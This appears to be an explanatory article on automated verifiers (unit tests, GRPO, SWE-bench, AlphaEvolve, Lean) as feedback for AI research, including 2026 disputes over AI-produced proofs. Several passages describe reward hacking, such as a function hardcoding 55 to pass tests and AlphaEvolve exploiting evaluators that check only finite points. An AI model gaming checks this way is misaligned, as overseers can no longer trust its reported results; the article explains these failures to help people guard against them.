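# Verifiers in the loop: tests, data analysis and experiments as feedback for AI research

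## How a verifier in the loop works

Developers of an AI system that does research need a way to tell its good work from its bad work. They can ask people to rate the work. They can also test it, for example by running unit tests on a program or a proof checker on a formal proof, scoring a predictive model on unseen data, or measuring a proposed compound in the laboratory. A *verifier* is a test procedure that takes a piece of work and returns a verdict or a score without asking for anyone's opinion. A single run of it is a *check*. The verifier is "in the loop" when the results of its checks shape what the AI system produces next or how developers train it.

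Researchers disagree about how much feedback from verifiers is worth. Some think a checkable outcome is a far stronger signal than an opinion. Others respond that passing a check is only a proxy for doing the work people wanted, or doubt that the most important research questions can be checked at all. The disagreement is easier to follow once you know how a verifier works, and a very small programming task can show most of that.

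### One task through the loop

The task, from Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to write a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence runs 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. The task comes with three unit tests, each of which calls the function on a known input and compares the output with a known answer. fib(0) must equal 0, fib(1) must equal 1 and fib(10) must equal 55.

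The *generator*, the AI system whose work is being checked, is here a language model that receives the description and writes a function. The verifier is a script of a few dozen lines. In nilenso's *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO*, a programming tutorial, such a script saves the generated code and the tests as two files, runs the tests in a separate process, and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the run takes longer than eight seconds. The script doesn't examine the code itself, so a function that calls itself and one that adds numbers in a loop both score 1 if they pass the tests.

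Running code from a language model carries some risk, because nobody has read it first. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose firewall blocked all network connections except those the experiment needed.

Besides a 1 or a 0, a run produces a log of which test failed, what the function returned and where it crashed. *Execution feedback* is the general term for everything that running the code reveals. An *agent*, an AI system that takes many steps on its own, can read the log and repair the function before it submits anything.

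### Evaluation and search

Developers use the result for evaluation, search and training. Evaluation measures how often the generator's work passes, without changing the generator. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, to do this. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, they draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model makes eight attempts at fib and two pass, its estimated pass@1 is 25%, its pass@2 is 46% and its pass@4 is 79%.

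A verifier can be used in *search*, which means generating many candidates and keeping the ones that score best, without changing the generator's weights. In the simplest form, best-of-n, the generator makes n attempts and the verifier picks one that passes. A version of Codex that Chen and colleagues had trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem. With a hundred attempts and the unit tests as the selector, it solved 77.5%. When they instead selected the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on running the code. The 77.5% figure is somewhat circular, because the same tests selected and graded the attempts. It measures how often at least one of a hundred attempts passes the tests, and a passing attempt may still be wrong if the tests are poor.

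Evolutionary search repeats the selection over many rounds. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the better ones, and an evaluator supplied by the user runs and scores each version. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next round. Three pass/fail tests would give such a process little guidance, because every correct fib scores the same. A user could add a score for speed. The recursive function needs about 2.7 million calls to compute fib(30), while a loop needs about thirty additions, so selection would favour the loop over several rounds.

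Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, it evolved programs that searched for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. Each program had a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score was the score of the best object it found in that time. One slow, expensive call to the language model could therefore produce a program that tested millions of candidates with little compute.

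Search of either form needs a verifier for the problem the user wants solved, whereas training can use verifiers for other problems. The blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* separates tasks that carry their own tests, like fib, from tasks that a program can check only with hidden information, like a competition mathematics problem with an answer key. Developers can use answer keys to train a model on thousands of solved problems, in the hope that the skill carries over to problems that nobody has solved, for which no key exists. The essay treats both AlphaEvolve and training as search against a verifier, where AlphaEvolve looks for a solution that passes and training looks for a generator whose solutions pass.

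### Training on human ratings

Training changes the generator's weights so that it produces more outputs that score well. This score is called the *reward*, and for several years the best-known way to get one for language models was to learn it from people.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out the procedure on video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which they preferred. A neural network, the *reward model*, then learned to give each clip a number, its reward, that would predict those choices. If clip A gets reward a and clip B gets reward b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. The researchers also assumed that people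 answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the prediction at 95% however large the lead. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to maximise the reward model's output. They used a learned model because such training needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people could comment on less than 1% of it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method to language models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices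 of people outside its training group with 69.6% accuracy. Applied to fib, this procedure would reward code, without running it, for resembling code people had preferred.

### Training on a verifier's results

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, keeps the practice loop but removes the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper by Lambert and colleagues on an openly documented family of language models, introduced the name. Researchers had been training models on checked answers since at least 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models successfully trained this way, and the rest of the industry adopted the method after their releases in late 2024 and early 2025.

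*Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus the usual penalty for drift. Its roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, where a program compares the final answer with the key, and instructions with constraints that a program can test. The team considered calling the method "RL with ground truth rewards". Lambert explains that this name would have been slightly inaccurate, because a unit test can confirm many different correct programs without comparing them to a single reference answer.

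What remains is to turn the 1s and 0s into changes of the weights. A widely used rule for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). (The rewards in that paper came from a trained reward model, and not directly from a verifier as nilenso's tutorial has it; the arithmetic is the same either way.) The generator makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt receives an *advantage*:

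advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Take again the eight attempts at fib of which two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, and their mean is 0.25. The passing attempts lie 0.75 above the mean and the failing ones 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training objective, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

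The same calculation for other outcomes shows where the learning signal comes from:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

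If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The deviation in the denominator is also zero, and programmers add a tiny constant to it so that the computation returns zero instead of an error. The generator therefore learns nothing from the group, because no attempt scored higher than another.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more precise version of this. With pass/fail rewards, the update from one prompt is a direction pointing from the failed attempts toward the successful ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This multiplier is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. Their result leaves out the drift penalty, which still affects the weights whatever the rewards are.

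Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For a problem it solves one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44%. The open-source training system described in *DAPO* (2025) discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. This saves computation on the updates but doesn't help with problems the model never solves, which presumably include many research problems.

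Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. With the division, a single success in a group of eight gets a weight of 2.65, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1.00, so training favors problems that are very hard or very easy for the model. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this puts less weight on questions with many failures and a few successes, which the model may learn the most from.

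### When the verdict is wrong

The three tests are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal people care about. The goal is a function that returns the right number for every n, but the tests cover only three values of n.

*False acceptance* means that a verifier passes bad work. A programmer might compute Fibonacci numbers from a closed formula with ordinary floating-point arithmetic and round the result. The function passes all three tests, but rounding errors start to make it wrong somewhere past n = 70. HumanEval's tests also missed mistakes of this sort. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extended version with 80 times as many tests, which lowered language models' pass rates by up to 28.9%.

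*False rejection* means that a verifier fails good work. Some authors set both fib(0) and fib(1) to 1, which makes fib(10) equal to 89. If the tests used that convention and the task description used the other, every correct function would fail. A time limit can also fail correct work. The recursive version of fib is correct, but for n = 50 it needs about 40 billion function calls and would not finish within eight seconds. Whether that counts as a false rejection depends on whether speed was part of the task, which the task description often leaves open. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names work that passes without being correct as the only way in which RLVR can fail, but these cases suggest that false rejection is another.

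A function that returns n when n is below 2 and 55 for everything else would pass all three tests without doing the computation they are meant to check. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the verifier without achieving the goal it stands for. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2017 that simple hand-made reward functions often lead to it. Reward hacking does not require any intention to cheat. If this function were one of the two passing attempts in the group of eight, it would receive the same +1.73 as the correct one, and training would make both more likely.

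Search can have the same problem, even though it involves no training. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve's runs. For example, some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator that checks only a finite set of points can accept a function that dips below zero between them.

The standard precaution is a *held-out test*, in which the developer keeps some data or tasks away from the system during training and search, and uses them only afterwards to check whether a gain is real. For fib, a single hidden test that fib(20) is 6,765 would catch the function that always answers 55. *CVEvolve* (2026), which presents an agent that searches for data-processing algorithms, warns that a search guided by a score can fit the development data too closely without a safeguard of this kind. The test protects against this only while its data stays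 separate from development. *Tulu 3* used one set of benchmarks to choose among versions of its models and kept another set for the final models alone. The nilenso tutorial, which is meant only as a demonstration, trains on ten problems taken from HumanEval, so a later score on those ten would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

### Graded scores and step-by-step checks

A verifier can give partial credit instead of a bare pass or fail. Lambert mentions credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. This can help training when all eight attempts in a group fail, because some may pass more tests than others, and GRPO needs such differences in reward. But partial credit can also reward attempts that are no closer to a solution. For example, a version of fib that simply returns its input earns two-thirds of the credit by passing the tests for 0 and 1. When Chen and colleagues evaluated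 Codex on APPS, another set of programming problems, they counted only complete solutions rather than the share of tests passed.

Graded scores work better when a better score means the candidate is actually closer to the goal. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between the cylinders rather than a count of touching pairs, which would have given no credit for a near miss. The search was faster and more successful with the distance-based score.

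Verifiers also differ in when they check an attempt. The three tests check the final outcome, and GRPO then gives every token of the attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one) the same advantage. If an attempt has correct base cases but one wrong sign in the recursion, its correct lines are marked down along with the wrong one. This hardly matters for a four-line function, but when an agent takes hundreds of steps, a single number at the end gives little information about which steps were good. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, makes this criticism of most existing RLVR methods.

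The alternative is to score each step. *DeepSeekMath* tried both methods on mathematics problems. In the step-by-step version, each step's reward was normalised across the group, and a token's advantage was the sum of the rewards for the steps that ended at or after it. An early mistake therefore no longer lowered the advantage of a sound later step. This version outperformed the outcome-only one. The step scores came from a trained model because no program could check whether a line of informal reasoning was sound. Proof checkers can check each step in formal mathematics, but in most other work a verifier can check only the final result, and scoring the steps requires a learned judge.

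## Verifiers in software and mathematics

A computer can run a program or check a formal proof without outside help, so most verifiers that AI developers use come from software and mathematics. These verifiers check different things and fail in different ways.

### Unit tests

Before HumanEval, researchers often graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. The usual measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words two texts share. Chen and colleagues showed that Codex's wrong programs often got higher BLEU scores than its correct ones, so they graded functional correctness instead. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines functional correctness as producing the expected output for all valid inputs, though in practice a test suite covers only some of them. Each HumanEval problem consists of a function's name and arguments,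 an English description and the tests. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from GitHub, where people had already posted solutions to many published exercises.

Training needs far more problems than a team can write by hand. To train Codex further, Chen and colleagues collected about 10,000 problems from programming competitions and similar sites, and about 40,000 more from open-source projects. For the open-source problems, they ran each project's own tests, recorded what each function received and returned, and turned the records into unit tests. A solution passes these tests only if it reproduces the recorded outputs, including any caused by bugs in the existing code. They then had Codex attempt every problem 100 times and dropped the ones it never solved, which removed problems with broken tests but also problems that were too hard.

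Another way to vet tests is to run them on programs already known to be right or wrong. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) started from competition problems with about 25 machine-generated tests each. It kept a problem only if its tests accepted more than 90% of users' correct solutions and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones. After further filtering, 4,903 problems remained.

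Tests that pass this filter can still mislead, and the same tests are much less reliable on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose a suite barely passes, accepting 90% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, and a generator solves the problem one time in twenty. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are correct and 45 of those pass, while 950 are wrong and 95 of those pass. About two-thirds of the passing programs are wrong. If the generator solved the problem half the time, only 10% of them would be.

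Checking a program takes little time or money. Venkatkrishna and colleagues put the time to score one program during training at about 300 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond to compare an answer with a key. At that rate, a million checks take 83 hours and cost a few dollars on an ordinary rented processor. Preparing an environment in which the code will run can take more effort, especially in compiled languages without a mature package manager.

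This is one reason for interest in models that predict whether code is correct without running it. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained such models to pick the one correct program out of two to five candidates. Their best model, with 14 billion parameters, succeeded 88% of the time when the wrong candidates passed at most half of their tests, and 67% of the time when they passed 70 to 90%. It therefore did worst when the wrong programs were almost right, which is when developers have the most use for real tests.

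### Tests from real software projects

HumanEval's problems are short and self-contained. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs to real software. They went through about 90,000 proposed code changes in twelve popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and added or changed tests. The AI system receives the issue report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to produce a patch.

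Two sets of tests then grade the patch. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass after the developers' own fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Suppose a project's fib(0) returns 1 when it should return 0. The fail-to-pass test checks that fib(0) equals 0, and a pass-to-pass test might check that fib(10) equals 55. A patch that makes the function return 0 for every input passes the first and fails the second. Real tasks average about nine fail-to-pass tests and 120 tests in total, and a patch must pass all of them.

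These checks are slower than HumanEval's because the grader has to rebuild the right version of each project with all its libraries. The benchmark's software allows up to thirty minutes per patch by default. The tests can also misjudge patches, because the projects' developers wrote them to confirm one particular repair. A test may require an error message that the issue report never mentions, so that a valid patch fails, or it may leave part of the issue untested. Later audits found both faults, and maintainers of the projects said they would not have accepted some of the patches that passed.

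### Partial credit

SWE-bench gives no credit for a patch that passes most of its tests, and most training on unit tests works the same way. Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding the share of tests passed can make a model overfit to easy tests, and they propose to weight each test by its difficulty. If a fraction ρ of the generator's attempts pass a test, the test gets the weight

w = e^(−αρ)

where α controls how quickly easy tests lose weight. Take eight attempts at fib that all pass the tests for 0 and 1, while only two pass the test for 10. With α = 2, the weights are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.61, and a function that simply returns its input earns 31% of the available credit instead of two-thirds. Many easy tests could still add up to more than one hard test, so the method also divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. That halves the weight of the two easy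 tests and brings the function's credit down to 18%. A separate reward for passing the whole suite keeps complete solutions ahead.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 7,400 problems and report gains of up to 8.83% in pass@1 over the methods they compared, with almost no extra computing time. Their scheme gives more credit for passing tests that few attempts pass, which assumes that those tests are hard and not faulty. If a test had the wrong expected answer for fib(10), the few attempts that happened to match it would earn the most credit.

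### Property-based testing and fuzzing

A unit test requires someone to know the right answer in advance. *Property-based testing* replaces the answer with a rule that every correct output must satisfy, and the computer generates the inputs. For a Fibonacci function fib, the rule could be that fib(n) = fib(n−1) + fib(n−2) for every n from 2 to 100. Hypothesis, a widely used Python library, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, the library searches for a simpler one that also fails, which makes the bug easier to find.

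This rule catches two faulty functions that passed the original three tests. The one that returns 55 for every n above 1 breaks it immediately. The one that uses floating-point arithmetic breaks it at its first wrong number, somewhere past n = 70, and a hundred random inputs will very likely include one that exposes such an error. But a function that returns 0 for every n also satisfies the rule, because 0 = 0 + 0. Programmers therefore combine properties with a few ordinary tests, and in this case fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1 would be enough.

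*Fuzzing* needs even less preparation. A fuzzer feeds a program random or slightly altered inputs, often thousands per second, and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches and keep the inputs that reach new parts, so they too run an evolutionary search, in their case for failures. A crash on a valid input is almost always a real fault. Fuzzing does not catch a program that runs smoothly but returns the wrong answer, unless the tester has a second program to compare it with. The extended version of HumanEval makes this comparison on thousands of new inputs, generated by altering existing ones, and takes a reference solution's outputs as the right answers.

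### Measured performance

When the goal is a quantity, such as speed, the verifier runs the work and measures the result. A verifier for speed must also check that the output is still correct, because a program can run faster by skipping some of the work. Timings also vary between runs because other processes share the machine. Suppose 1,000 candidate programs are equally fast and their timings vary with a standard deviation of 2%. The fastest of the 1,000 measurements will be more than 6% faster than the average by luck. Timing that program again removes most of its apparent advantage.

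Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its data, plays a similar role in machine-learning research. Some AI agents already learn from experiments scored this way. A run may take minutes for a small model and weeks for a large one, so researchers usually test an idea on small models first, but an improvement found there sometimes disappears at full size. Loss on the training data can also fall because the model has memorised it, so a sound verifier measures loss on data the model was not trained on.

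Mathematical constructions can be checked exactly. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 three researchers, assisted by Anthropic's Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for all twelve sizes below 2,000 with no known example. The smallest has 668 rows, and mathematicians had been looking for one that size since 2005, when they found one with 428. A program can confirm it in well under a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

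The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a researcher at Anthropic found with Claude in July 2026 was about as easy to check. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. Refuting this takes a formula for a map, a calculation of its determinant and two points that the map sends to the same place. Verifying the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant, took less than a day, according to Liu.

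### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), used exact checks of this sort to guide a search. One task was to find large *cap sets*. In eight dimensions, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all equal or all different. A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line.

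In FunSearch, the language model wrote only a short function that assigned a priority to each point. A fixed program then went through all 6,561 points in order of priority and added each one that didn't complete a line with two points already in the set. The score was the size of the resulting set. After about a million attempts, the search found a function that produced a cap set of 512 points; the previous record was 496. Any two points determine the third on their line, so checking the new set takes about 131,000 steps.

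AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*, extends the method from one short function to whole programs with hundreds of lines. A run goes through these steps:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator, which may return several scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, together with a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
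3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of passages of old code and the new code that should replace them. The original system used a fast Gemini model for quantity and a larger one for quality.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program in stages, starting with quick and easy tests. A program that does badly on these never reaches the expensive ones.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores. The database favours high scorers but also maintains separate populations and programs with different strengths, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

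Staged evaluation saves a lot of computing. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and only the candidates that pass the quick test get the full one. If 5% of 1,000 candidates pass, the search needs about 520 hours instead of 10,000. However, the quick test can reject a program that would have done well on the full test. Novikov and colleagues consider it reasonable to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, whereas FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most twenty minutes on one processor.

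AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. It did this by evolving a numerical search procedure, which was scored on how few multiplications the methods it found needed. The final method is correct if 4,096 equations hold exactly, which a computer can confirm without rounding.

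The language model in AlphaEvolve doesn't learn during a run. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) instead trained their model during the run on the one problem they wanted solved, with the evaluator's score as the reward. They used an open model, spent a few hundred dollars on computing per problem, and report a better bound than AlphaEvolve's for a problem by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers. *CVEvolve* (2026) applied evolutionary search to algorithms for scientific data. Liu observes that such systems work best when a program can compute the objective as a number.

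### Proof checkers

Most mathematical research produces proofs, which have no natural score. Lean, the best-known proof checker in AI research, gives each proof a pass or a fail. A mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of logic. Bugs in the software that helps to write the proof don't make the check less reliable, because it depends only on the kernel being correct.

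In Lean, one could prove that the fast and the recursive versions of fib return the same number for every n, which no amount of testing could establish. Such a proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, unless the author has marked a step as unproved with the keyword "sorry" or added an axiom, which could assume the conclusion. A reader can find both with a single command.

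It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero also gives 0, so a conjecture that involves subtraction can become trivially true or false when translated into Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof.

These mistranslations matter less when Lean's results serve only as training data. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof. A language model first translated about a million problems from English into Lean, often in many versions, which gave some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then treated each statement like a board game, in which the position is the list of goals left to prove and a move is a command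 such as "use induction on n". Lean carries out the move and returns either the new goals or an error. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many are still needed, and a tree search explores the promising ones.

When no goals remain, the proof is complete, and its moves become training data for the network. Each move reduces the reward by one point, so training favours short proofs. AlphaProof also tries to disprove each statement, so false statements can be useful too. A mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise because Lean checks proofs against the statement as written.

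A generator learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so for very hard problems AlphaProof can generate many variants, including easier ones, and train on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it reached silver-medal level. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total.

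Researchers have since applied formal proof search to open problems. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present the first large-scale evaluation of this approach in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. Outside competitions, a correct proof of the wrong statement is of little use, so the problem has to be translated accurately into formal language.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

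Checking a short Lean proof takes seconds, though a very long one may take hours. Producing a proof used to take far longer. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team of mathematicians spent about a year and a half formalising one difficult theorem. AI systems now do this much faster. Axiom Prover, the leading system on Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, has solved 264 of them.

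In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. According to company figures reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the proof took 88 hours to develop and 17 hours to formalise and verify. The Lean version has about 230,000 lines. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay on the announcement, cites an outside estimate that the work would have cost a customer around $22 million. The essay found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code, audited its axioms and compared its statements with the official problem.

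*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean code with the accompanying paper and finds that they contain different arguments. One lemma in the accompanying paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes it a weaker result. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's acceptance of the code is evidence for the theorem but not for the written proof. They do not claim that the accompanying paper is wrong.

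They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to write the argument in Lean. At x = 0, the faulty factorisation gives −1 instead of 1. The chatbot returned a correct Lean proof with the right factorisation. Anyone who took that proof as a check on the original argument would have concluded that the original was sound.

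Hansen told Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code is therefore mainly a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, because they can't assume that Lean has confirmed its lemmas.

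A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, concerned the statement that was proved. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists, which is part of another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the official problem description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI had established, unless the proof also supplies further properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but this objection rests on the wording of the prize problem, so running Lean could not settle it. A follow-up on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, describes the committee's assessments as mainly checks that the formal statements match the claims in English.

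### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof, and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its next large release, on 6 October, was less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, written by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. The claims listed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* include a partial result toward the Riemann hypothesis and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard it is to find approximate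 solutions to some computing problems.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A company representative put the share released without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures don't quite add up to 100%, possibly because they count different things. Coverage may also vary by field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty. He said that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, as quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

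Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. OpenAI says its own audit found the faults, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the original argument at the wrong sign.

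Outside reviewers have since found more mistakes. OSVerify, a reviewing tool, uses one language-model agent to propose errors in a proof and another to judge whether they are real. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports that the tool found nontrivial mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it examined, and that human experts confirmed them. Liu, who works with the tool's developers and lists the preprints under the October release, says the main conclusions survived revision. These results show that OpenAI's internal review missed real mistakes in prominent papers. They can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole collection, because the eleven preprints were not a random sample; each claimed to solve a central problem in its field.

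For results without a Lean proof, expert reading is still the main way to catch errors. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. An earlier OpenAI model had attempted ten unpublished research problems, and reviewers judged about five of the attempts correct. OpenAI selected the October manuscripts from a much larger number of attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain serious errors, Infobae reports. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unformalised results, because anyone who tries thousands of problems and keeps the apparent successes will also keep some convincing but wrong proofs.

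The formalised results also need further checks. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the result families, recommends matching the Lean files to the papers theorem by theorem and then running them through the kernel independently. Lean does not check whether a result is new, important or readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

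Formal proofs may soon be too long for anyone to read. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Liu, he released it as a Lean formalisation, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. To trust a proof like this, mathematicians have to run the kernel on it independently and carefully read the definitions and the final statement.

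The table compares the verifiers described so far. The times are rough and vary with the task.

| Verifier | What it checks | Time per check | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Outputs for chosen inputs | Under a second to several seconds | Writing and vetting the tests | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs |
| Project tests, as in SWE-bench | Whether a patch resolves an issue and breaks nothing else | Seconds to half an hour | Rebuilding each project's software | Rejects valid patches that differ from the developers' own; accepts incomplete ones |
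| Property-based tests | A general rule, on generated inputs | Seconds | Finding a rule that excludes wrong programs | Accepts wrong programs that obey the rule |
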